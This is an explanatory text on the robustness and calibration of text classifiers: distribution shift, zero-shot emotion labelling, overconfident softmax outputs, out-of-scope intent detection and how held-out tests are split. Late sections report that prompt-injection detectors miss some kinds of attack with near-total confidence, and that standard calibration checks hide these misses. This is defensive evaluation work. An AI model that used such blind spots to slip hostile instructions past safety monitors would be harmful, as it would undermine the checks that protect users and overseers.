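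Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring effective robustness. When researchers train many models from scratch, accuracy on the new data usually rises predictably with accuracy on the original data. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the new data exceeds that prediction. It can be zero even for a model that is more accurate than other models on both kinds of data, so a low value doesn't mean pretraining is useless.

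The study first established the trend using 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 models pretrained on other data against it. Some of the pretrained models did far better than predicted on sketches of the same objects. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the original ones, none beat the prediction by more than 1.8 points. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

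They then altered ImageNet in four ways, so that they knew which kind of shift they were testing.

| Change between training and test | Kind of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint predicts the label in training but not in the test | In-support | Close to zero |
| The classes occur in different proportions | In-support | Close to zero |
| Random tints appear only in the test | Out-of-support | Substantial |
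| The test pictures are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Making the biases in the first two cases stronger or weaker did not change the result.

Failures on natural collections are harder to classify as problems of extrapolation or bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a new collection, then used it to split the new pictures into those that could pass for ImageNet pictures and those that could not. Pretraining helped much more with the second group for sketches and for a collection of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. It helped little with either group for ImageNet-V2, possibly because that collection contains harder photographs, which would be a problem of neither extrapolation nor bias.

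In practice a classifier may face both problems at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, with training pictures from 2002 to 2012 and test pictures from 2016 and 2017. Classifiers also tend to do badly on regions with few training pictures. The study tried a pretrained model and, separately, a method that retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups. Each improved accuracy on the worst region beyond the trend, but they corrected errors on mostly different pictures. Using both corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone.

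### Sixty-four examples against a full dataset

If the base model can extrapolate, the labelled examples need not cover every kind of input, and a developer can focus on removing shortcuts from a small set of examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut.

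They took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed, from blond to another colour or the reverse. Age, hairstyle and everything else were therefore equally common under both labels in the resulting 64 pictures. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pictures and measured its accuracy on whichever of four groups it classified worst, out of blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men.

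Fine-tuning CLIP on the 64 pictures gave high overall accuracy and much better effective robustness than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. The full collection gave little improvement over the trend for models trained from scratch, as one would expect if the shortcut were the problem. The 64 pictures included no men, so the classifier had to extrapolate to men, and CLIP did this better than a model trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but they needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy.

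Editing pictures worked better than simply choosing equal numbers from each group. Someone building a text classifier could do something similar by changing an email's phishing request into a harmless one while keeping its footer, topic and tone. But the CelebA result depends on knowing what to hold fixed. Hair colour is easy to identify and edit in a picture, whereas the difference between an abusive comment and an acceptable one may depend on the whole text. The result also doesn't establish that 64 examples are enough in general, since most classifiers have more labels and less clear boundaries between them.

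### Earlier evidence from text

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) compared models such as BERT with older text classifiers, including networks that read a text one word at a time. The pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Larger pretrained models were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining text could help.

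A better base model may also reduce reliance on a shortcut if some training examples contradict it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Tu and colleagues (2020), who argue that pretrained language models generalise better from such counterexamples. In MNLI, for instance, a model that learns more from the few pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule could rely on that rule less. This is an exception to the simple rule for images, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard it as a form of extrapolation from rare examples.

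*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five tasks, and compared fine-tuned models with prompted large language models. Yuan and colleagues thought many earlier tests were too easy, so they paired datasets that differ a good deal. With enough labelled data, fine-tuned models clearly did better on familiar inputs, but large models with a few examples in the prompt tended to do better on unfamiliar ones.

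In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) make the related argument that many standard OOD tests no longer reveal much about good fine-tuned models, which do nearly as well on them as on familiar data. The film-review classifier that scored slightly higher on business reviews is an example. But their models still had sizeable gaps on contrast sets, which make small edits to a text that change its correct label, and larger models did not close those gaps.

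The two results are compatible. A new collection of reviews mostly tests whether a classifier can handle other topics and wording, which pretraining helps with. A contrast set often changes the correct answer but leaves the shortcut in place. Doing well on new reviews is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would do well on a contrast set.

### Ten emotion datasets in five languages

Fine-tuned and prompted models need to be compared again as the large models improve. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) did this in October and November 2026 for *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They used ten social-media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and asked each system to label a text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They kept only texts with exactly one of these labels, so the test includes no texts that fall outside all four.

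Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, both versions of the older encoder XLM-R with further training on emotions. The company tabularisai trained one on synthetic texts written by language models. The other, XLM-EMO, was trained on real emotion datasets. They fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting classifier on that dataset and all the others. They compared these classifiers with five zero-shot systems, which received a question and a description of each emotion but no labelled examples. Two, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B, are general language models, and the other three are decision models, which return a probability for each option.

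The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. The second column of scores leaves out two datasets used in XLM-EMO's earlier training.

| System | Fine-tuned on | Ten datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai encoder | Target dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| XLM-EMO | Target dataset | – | 0.690 |
| Jev | Nothing | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Decisions | Nothing | 0.707 | 0.681 |
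| GPT-6 Luna | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.680 |
| Strands Decider 2B | Nothing | 0.669 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Nothing | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| tabularisai encoder | Another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| XLM-EMO | Another dataset | – | 0.596 |
| tabularisai encoder | Nothing | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| XLM-EMO | Nothing | – | 0.616 |

After fine-tuning on the target dataset, the two encoders scored almost the same on it, at 0.694 and 0.690. On texts from the other datasets, XLM-EMO's macro-F1 was about 0.06 higher. This roughly fits the logistic-regression argument, since the labelled data determined the result on the target dataset and the starting point mattered on the others. But Piccolo and colleagues did not design the study to test that argument, and the encoders differ in more than one way, because XLM-EMO also had extra training on Twitter posts.

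Fine-tuning a model on the wrong dataset can lower its score. XLM-EMO scored 0.616 as published and 0.596 after fine-tuning on some other emotion dataset, possibly because the new training damaged what it had learned from a wider range of texts. The tabularisai encoder improved from 0.525 to 0.553 on ten datasets, but it had started from a lower score.

### How close zero-shot systems come

Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna scored on average about one point below encoders trained on the target dataset. The data don't establish that they match those encoders. For Jev compared with the tabularisai encoder, the 90% confidence interval runs from 4.0 points behind to 0.7 points ahead. Piccolo and colleagues had decided to treat differences of up to two points as negligible. Even if the true difference were zero, they would have needed test sets about four to seven times as large for a good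 chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

The average also hides large differences in both directions. On BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, the three best zero-shot systems beat the encoders trained on it by 13 to 16 points. On GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit posts, they lost by 17 to 22 points. For a dataset outside the study, the statistical model's 95% range for Jev runs from 22 points behind to 20 points ahead. A developer therefore can't infer much about a new task from the one-point average.

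Part of the loss on GoEmotions may come from how it defines its labels. The original annotators used many fine-grained emotions, and the four-label version combines a wide range of positive ones under *joy*. Of 2,034 texts with that label, Jev assigned 306 to *anger* and 169 to *sadness*. The encoder trained on GoEmotions assigned 126 and 40. If the dataset's use of *joy* differs from the everyday one, a model can learn the difference from labelled examples but may not learn it from a short description. GoEmotions also has by far the largest training set, with 24,802 texts, which could also explain the result. BRIGHTER had only 1,388 training texts, but zero-shot systems had no clear advantage on two Italian datasets of about the same size.

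Encoders are easier to beat when they are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. In this setting, the three best zero-shot systems beat the tabularisai encoder by about 15 points and XLM-EMO by about 8. The lead over the tabularisai encoder should extend to new datasets, but the lead over XLM-EMO is less certain. Each system was significantly better than XLM-EMO on only one to three of the eight datasets, and two of the systems were significantly worse on one. The comparison also averages over all possible training datasets, including poor choices. When Piccolo and colleagues picked the best training dataset for each test, which a developer could not do without labelled test data, Jev's average lead fell to 7.1 points over the tabularisai encoder and 4.8 over XLM-EMO.

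The best training dataset was often from the same collection as the test texts but in a different language. For example, French posts from Universal Joy were good training data for German posts from the same collection. For XLM-EMO, having training and test texts in the same language made no measurable difference. This suggests that sharing a collection and labelling method can matter more than sharing a language, at least when the base model already handles both languages.

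Nobody outside the companies knows whether the closed models' training data included these public datasets, a weakness that affects the zero-shot results but mostly not the encoder results. Piccolo and colleagues also wrote their analysis plan after seeing each system's average score, but before running any statistical comparisons.

### Decision models

Several decision models came out in September and October 2026. According to AI Engineer's profile *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe AI's model Jev was announced on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe offers three types of question, which ask Jev to choose an option, score a text against a rubric, or estimate whether a statement is true. TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to the same profile, developers still have to test Jev's accuracy on their own tasks.

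TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture, and OpenAI has not documented how its Decisions service works internally. Decisions may only read the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the possible answers. Piccolo and colleagues compared Decisions running on GPT-6 Luna with the same model writing out its answers. The scores differed by 0.1 points, and they showed equivalence within one point. When they sent one request at a time, the written answers took 5.4 times as long. The Decisions format therefore saved time without improving the labels, although OpenAI's settings may also give the two services different amounts of internal computation.

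In an earlier evaluation that Piccolo and colleagues cite, *Emo-Jev* (2026), Jev scored 0.629 and the best of five language models scored 0.673. That evaluation also covered sentiment, sarcasm and humour, and ran each system only once. Jev's good result on four emotions may therefore not carry over to related tasks.

Price is now a weaker argument for a small encoder. In this study, all three online services cost about $0.02 per thousand requests, although Piccolo and colleagues could confirm only GPT-6 Luna's price from an official list. In Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, even the cheapest large model cost more than ten times that amount, while an encoder cost a third to a half of it. The two studies used different texts, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

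### Why one two-billion-parameter model beat another

Unlike the other two decision models, Strands Decider 2B can run on a developer's own machines. It scored 9.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B, though both come from the same base model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Qwen3.5-2B was trained to follow instructions and write answers. Strands Decider instead adds a LoRA adapter and a read-out head, a small layer that turns the model's internal vectors into one probability per option. Its developers trained the adapter partly by distillation, which means they taught the model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, Qwen3.5-4B.

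Training must account for Strands Decider's lead over Qwen3.5-2B, because the lead remained when both models chose among options. Qwen3.5-2B normally writes its answer as a word, so Piccolo and colleagues used a method called label scoring to make it choose. They gave it the usual prompt, calculated how probable each of the four labels was as the next piece of text, and normalized the results with a softmax. Its score changed by only 0.1 points, and Strands Decider remained 9.6 points ahead.

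Strands Decider scored within two points of its larger teacher, Qwen3.5-4B, so it had apparently learned to do this task about as well, but no better. The experiment can't show how much distillation contributed, because nobody trained the same adapter without it. The training data for the read-out head is also undocumented and might include similar emotion texts.

The ten-point figure depends partly on the instructions, which were in Italian for all five languages. On the German, Spanish and French texts, Strands Decider led by 13.0 points with Italian instructions and by 6.4 when the instructions matched the language of the text. Nearly all of the change came from Qwen3.5-2B scoring higher. Qwen3.5-2B's scores also varied more across four versions of the prompt with different wording and order of options, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 1.2 for Strands Decider.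 On one small Italian dataset, its scores on the best and worst versions were 31 points apart. It also chose the first option about 36% of the time, when an unbiased choice would give 25%.

### Does zero-shot accuracy rise with size?

Comparing these two models suggests that training can matter as much as size, and a broader benchmark supports this. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models with up to 12 billion parameters on 22 English datasets, none of which he used for training. The datasets covered sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, and included BANKING77.

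The models match a text to a label in different ways. Inference models predict whether the text implies a sentence such as "This text is about sport". Embedding models turn the text and each label description into vectors and choose the label whose vector is closest to the text's. Rerankers, built for search engines, score how relevant each label description is to the text. Generative models pick an answer from a multiple-choice list. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from the same series, using macro-F1 averaged over all 22 datasets.

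| Kind of model | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | DeBERTa-v3 base | 0.55 | DeBERTa-v3 large | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.58 | Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 0.59 |
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker 0.6B | 0.61 | Qwen3-Reranker 8B | 0.72 |
| Generative | Gemma 3 270M | 0.28 | Gemma 3 1B | 0.36 |
| Generative | Qwen3 4B | 0.65 | Qwen3 8B | 0.66 |

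Making the embedding model 13 times larger added one point, while the same increase added 11 points for the reranker. Much of the sharp improvement that Aarab describes in generative models between 3 and 8 billion parameters comes from comparing different model series. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini both scored 0.43, while the similarly sized Qwen3 4B scored 0.65. Doubling Qwen3 to 8 billion parameters added only one point.

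Training a model to match texts with labels made a large difference even at the size of an ordinary encoder. The larger BERT scored 0.30 after pretraining alone and 0.53 after further training on sentence pairs like those in MNLI. The best embedding model, GTE-large, reached 0.62, more than some generative models several times its size. These scores may be somewhat too high because some models could have seen the public datasets in pretraining. Aarab left out models whose published training lists included these datasets, but many lists are incomplete.

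Size also helped some tasks more than others. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker to the 8-billion one raised the intent average from 0.55 to 0.70, but the emotion average only from 0.45 to 0.49. Between Qwen3 4B and 8B, the emotion score fell from 0.37 to 0.32. One of the two emotion datasets has 32 labels, and people may disagree about which of several similar emotions a text expresses. A larger model can't infer from the label names alone how a particular group of annotators settled such cases.

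## Why is the classifier confident when no label fits?

The bank's three probabilities always sum to one, so each shows only how well a label fits compared with the other two. A label that fits badly can still get 94% if the others fit even worse. On CLINC150, a standard test of this problem, a fine-tuned BERT labelled 97% of ordinary queries correctly but recognised only 40% of those that fit none of its labels. Developers can add an "other" label, set a minimum probability, or rescale the probabilities after training. These fixes work best on inputs like the ones used to set them up.

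### How the softmax hides a poor fit

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for *lost card*, *balance* and *transfer* give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Suppose a customer then asks for a mortgage. All three labels fit worse, and each logit falls by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, but the probabilities stay the same.

They match because each logit in the second set is 3 lower than in the first. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels:

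$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A label whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable, whether the logits are high or low. The replacement-card label might get that lead on the mortgage question for a trivial reason, such as the question starting with "Can I get", as many requests for a replacement card do.

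Fine-tuning doesn't directly train the overall level of the logits. For each message, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for every other label. These derivatives sum to zero, so the upward push on the correct logit equals the total downward push on the others. The overall level can still differ between familiar and unfamiliar messages, and some OOD detectors use it by computing an energy score.

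A developer can also drop the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. DOC, a method from 2017, gives each label its own yes-or-no probability and rejects a message if no label reaches its threshold. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) compares DOC with a softmax classifier that rejects a message if its top label's probability is below a minimum. In one setting, the researchers left a quarter of the labels out of training and counted messages with those labels as out-of-scope. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

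| Dataset | Out-of-scope, softmax | Out-of-scope, DOC | Known labels, softmax | Known labels, DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 63.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 87.9 |
| StackOverflow | 37.9 | 65.3 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| BANKING77 | 46.1 | 63.5 | 85.0 | 84.1 |

DOC scored 17 to 27 points higher on the out-of-scope messages and at most one point lower on the known labels. It also sets a different threshold for each label, so the separate probabilities may not explain the whole gain. Xu and colleagues' own method, which measures distance from the training examples, scored higher than DOC on out-of-scope messages but lower on known labels.

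### Inputs far from the training data

For one class of networks, mathematicians can prove that confidence becomes extreme far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose only nonlinear steps are of a simple kind, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

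$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the logits of labels $i$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(V_i - V_j)\,x + (a_i - a_j),$$

where $V_i$ is the row of $V$ for label $i$. The first term grows without limit, so one label pulls further and further ahead and its probability approaches 1. If the constants are zero and the logits start at 2, 1 and 0, the top label has a probability of 67%. Multiplying the input by five gives logits of 10, 5 and 0 and a probability of 99.3%.

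Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no region has two labels with identical rows in $V$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help because confidence on these inputs is high. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help either, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. In contrast, networks that score an input by its closeness to stored examples assign nearly equal probabilities to all labels when the input is far from the data.

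The theorem doesn't apply to BERT classifying a customer's message. It requires inputs that can be multiplied by ever larger numbers, and a message can't be scaled that way. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. BERT also uses attention and a smoother function than the ReLU, so its logits are not linear within regions. In the original BERT, a final step keeps each of the 768 numbers in the summary vector between −1 and 1, which limits how far apart two logits can get.

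A classifier can still be overconfident within that limit. If the weights for two labels differ by an average of only 0.02 in each of the 768 positions, their logits can differ by up to 15, enough to give one label over 99.9999% of their combined probability. BERT's design therefore allows extreme confidence, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will occur. The mortgage question also isn't especially far from the bank's training messages, since it is a short English sentence about money. Finding out how a text classifier treats such questions requires testing.

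### What BERT missed on CLINC150

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to test how classifiers handle queries that fit none of their labels. It has 22,500 queries under 150 labels from ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each label has 100 training queries, 20 validation queries and 30 test queries. Another 1,200 queries fit none of the labels, and 1,000 of these are for testing.

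Paid online workers wrote all the queries, so the out-of-scope ones have the same style as the rest. Some were failed attempts to write a query for one of the 150 labels. Others came from prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. One out-of-scope query is "how are my sports teams doing". Only about 69% of the queries from prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries were out-of-scope, which suggests that they are hard to collect reliably.

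Larson and colleagues tried three ways of handling these queries: adding a 151st label for everything else, rejecting queries whose top probability was below a threshold, and training a separate classifier to remove out-of-scope queries first. The table gives BERT's results in percent.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" label, 100 training examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
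| "Other" label, 250 training examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Probability threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Separate classifier, 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 in-scope examples | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| Separate classifier, all in-scope examples, with Wikipedia sentences added as out-of-scope | 96.0 | 40.4 |

The threshold did better than an "other" label trained on 100 examples, but almost half of the out-of-scope queries still had a top probability high enough to pass it.

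*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested a newer encoder, RoBERTa, fine-tuned with an "other" label on the version of the dataset that has 250 out-of-scope training examples. Its out-of-scope recall was 58.1%, about the same as BERT's 59.2% seven years earlier, and its in-scope accuracy was 96.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the list of labels and permission to answer "out of scope", but no examples. Its out-of-scope recall was 85.6%, and its in-scope accuracy was 89.2%.

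Part of this gap may come from how readily each system rejects a query. The F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 10 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, while Claude wrongly rejected about 160. RoBERTa might catch many more out-of-scope queries if its developer let it reject as many in-scope ones as Claude did, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

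The better choice also depends on how often customers ask for something out-of-scope. In this test, where 18% of the queries were out-of-scope, RoBERTa and Claude had almost the same overall accuracy, at 89.1% and 88.5%. If their error rates on each kind of query stayed the same, RoBERTa would label more queries correctly as long as fewer than about 20% were out-of-scope. This comparison counts all errors equally, but a bank might prefer an unnecessary "Sorry, I can't help with that" to blocking the card of someone who asked about a mortgage. A company can also combine the two kinds of model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends messages to a larger model when a small classifier is uncertain about them.

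*Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports that two earlier papers on grouping texts with language models removed the out-of-scope queries from CLINC150 before testing. A high score on the remaining 150 labels doesn't show how a system handles a query that fits none of them.

### What an "other" label learns

An *other* label adds a row of weights to the classification head, and fine-tuning sets those weights from the examples the developer collected. Suppose the bank collects 100 messages about mortgages, insurance and opening hours, and after fine-tuning, a new mortgage question gets logits of 1, −2 and −3 for the old labels and 5 for *other*. The probability of *other* is then 98%.

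Another customer asks to rent a meeting room at the local branch. None of the 100 examples resembles this request, so the logit for *other* might be only −1. If the old labels have the same logits as before, *lost card* gets 83% and *other* gets 11%. The bank intended *other* to mean "none of the above", but the classifier learned to use it for messages like the examples.

When Larson and colleagues raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250, BERT's out-of-scope recall rose by 19 points. The gain probably came from the greater variety of out-of-scope examples rather than their larger share of the training data. Halving the number of in-scope examples nearly doubled that share but raised recall by only 0.6 points.

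Adding large amounts of unrelated text was less useful. For one version of the separate classifier, Larson and colleagues added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 out-of-scope queries. BERT's recall was 40.4%, compared with 46.5% without them, probably because it could learn to tell Wikipedia sentences from customers' requests by style alone, which fails on out-of-scope requests written in the usual style. However, the version without Wikipedia also used far fewer in-scope examples, so the added sentences may not explain the whole difference. Some weaker models improved with them.

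Even 59.2% may be too optimistic for a real service. Larson and colleagues did not let queries from the same prompt appear in both training and testing, but all their OOD queries came from the same collection effort. Lang and colleagues describe the lack of representative OOD examples as a major challenge for the field. They also describe outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give all its labels equal probability on known OOD examples. This avoids a catch-all label, but a developer still has to find suitable examples.

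Claude didn't need examples because it could compare a request with the names of the labels. A fine-tuned encoder normally never receives those names. In the classification head, *lost card* is just row one, and its meaning comes entirely from the labelled messages. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of the CLINC150 labels and tested it on queries from the other 75. It scored 0% because it had no rows for the new labels. Claude scored 93.9% on the same queries when given the list of new labels.

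### Measuring and correcting confidence

A bank could still use an overconfident classifier if it knew how much to lower the probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives its top label, always matches how often it is right. If such a classifier labels 100 messages with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the labels should be right.

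The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts $n$ test messages into $M$ bins by confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. The ECE is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of messages $|B_m|$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 messages with a mean confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of those right. It labels the other 200 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and gets 55% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, because one that gives every message the same probabilities, equal to how common each label is, would be perfectly calibrated.

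Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. For example, a message might have logits of 4 for *lost card*, 1 for another label and 0 for *transfer*. Doubling them doesn't change the predicted label, but it cuts the loss from 0.07 to 0.003 if *lost card* is correct. If *transfer* is correct, the loss rises from about 4 to 8, but the network gets few training messages wrong at this stage.

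Their remedy, temperature scaling, reverses this growth by dividing every logit by a positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled messages kept out of training. Dividing by $T = 2$ turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 94% to 74%. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes temperature scaling as widely adopted and uses it as the main benchmark for a newer method.

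### Why the temperature stops working

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 74% of the bank's held-out messages with logits of 4, 1 and 0, so a temperature of 2, which gives 74% confidence, is correct for them. The bank then opens its chat window, and the classifier correctly labels only half of the casual messages with the same logits, but its confidence is still 74%. Lowering that to 50% would take a temperature of about 5, which the bank couldn't have learned from the formal messages it used to choose the temperature. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

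No label fits the mortgage question, so all three should get a probability of zero, but no temperature can produce that. The question's logits of 1, −2 and −3 have the same differences as 4, 1 and 0, so its top label also gets 74%. Raising the temperature further brings the three probabilities closer together, but the top one always stays above one third.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of shift on image classifiers by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. A temperature chosen on undistorted photographs kept ECE low for mild distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In another test, networks trained on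 handwritten digits gave confident answers for pictures of letters with most of the methods compared.

Pretrained text classifiers may be less vulnerable than these image networks. Lang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett in which BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated on new domains than an older, overconfident model without pretraining. But the original labels still applied in those domains, so the study is weak evidence that pretrained classifiers would be less overconfident on the mortgage question.

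### Confident misses among prompt-injection detectors

A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions meant to divert a language model from its task. It usually has two labels, attack and harmless, so it can easily give a high-confidence *harmless* label to an attack unlike those in its training data. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each one, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied it to other kinds of input.

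The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Wherever a detector missed at least ten attacks of one kind, its mean confidence that they were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00. A rule that sends only low-confidence inputs to a person would let these attacks through.

The low thresholds explain much of this result. They ranged from an attack probability of 0.004 to 0.028, so any missed attack was classified as *harmless* with at least 97% confidence. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the mean attack probability of the misses was lower still, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. At ordinary thresholds, the misses would also include attacks with higher attack probabilities, so the mean confidence in *harmless* would probably be lower.

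A standard calibration check can overlook such misses when attacks are rare. For a detector, the bins can use the stated attack probability $p_i$ of each input instead of the top label's probability. Let $y_i$ be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. With $N$ inputs in total, bin $B$ contributes

$$\frac{|B|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{mean}(p_i) - \text{mean}(y_i)\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B}(p_i - y_i)\Bigr|$$

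to the ECE. Since $p_i - y_i$ is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, a single input can add at most $1/N$. Thirty confidently missed attacks among 10,000 inputs can therefore add at most 30/10,000, or 0.003. If the detector gives all 10,000 inputs an attack probability of zero and those 30 are the only attacks, the ECE is exactly 0.003, although the detector has missed every attack.

Biswas found a less extreme case in the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2. The test used 778 harmless documents and 60 with an inserted scam or piece of misinformation. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 over all 838 documents but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone, which means the detector gave the attacks an average attack probability of only about 9%. At the common threshold of 0.5, it would have missed at least 49 of the 60.

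Biswas writes that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 would pass a standard calibration audit. In this test it should have been a warning. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input an attack probability of zero would have had an ECE of 0.072. The same ECE can be good or bad depending on how common attacks are.

The error on attacks alone is also a poor measure of calibration. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a 7.2% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated on this test, since 7.2% of them are attacks, but its error on the attacks would be 0.928. The error of 0.907 therefore shows that the detector gave real attacks low probabilities, but not that those probabilities were miscalibrated. A developer who wants to know how many attacks get through at a given threshold can measure recall, provided the test includes the kinds of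 attack the detector will face.

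## How is accuracy on unfamiliar data measured?

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a random sample of their own labelled texts, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on texts from other sources. Leaving a whole source, period or category out of training and testing on it gives a better estimate. When Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts this way in *When Benchmarks Lie*, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Such tests can still mislead if, for example, nearly all the test texts have the same label. Some methods estimate accuracy without any new labels, but none can work for every kind of shift in the data.

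### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Suppose a company builds a filter for malicious prompts. The company collects malicious examples from a jailbreak forum and a hacking contest, and harmless ones from office emails and homework questions. It shuffles them all and sets aside 20% for testing, so each test prompt comes from a collection that also supplied thousands of training prompts. A filter that has learned only to recognise the four collections will get every test prompt right, but it will have no basis for judging a prompt from any other source.

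In real benchmarks, the dataset a prompt came from can largely predict its label. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar datasets for most tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. Based on the published counts, giving every prompt its dataset's more common label would be correct for about 90% of the prompts.

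The datasets are also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using a language model's internal activations. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

### Leaving out a source, a period or a category

A developer who expects text from new sources can leave one source out of training and test on it. A developer who is mainly worried about language changing can train on texts up to a certain date and test on later ones, as Holzinger and Colletti did with scientific papers. Splitting the texts randomly would hide the effect of that change, because a comment from March 2020 is easier to classify when the training set contains comments from April 2020. The gap between the training and test texts should be about as long as the classifier will run between retrainings.

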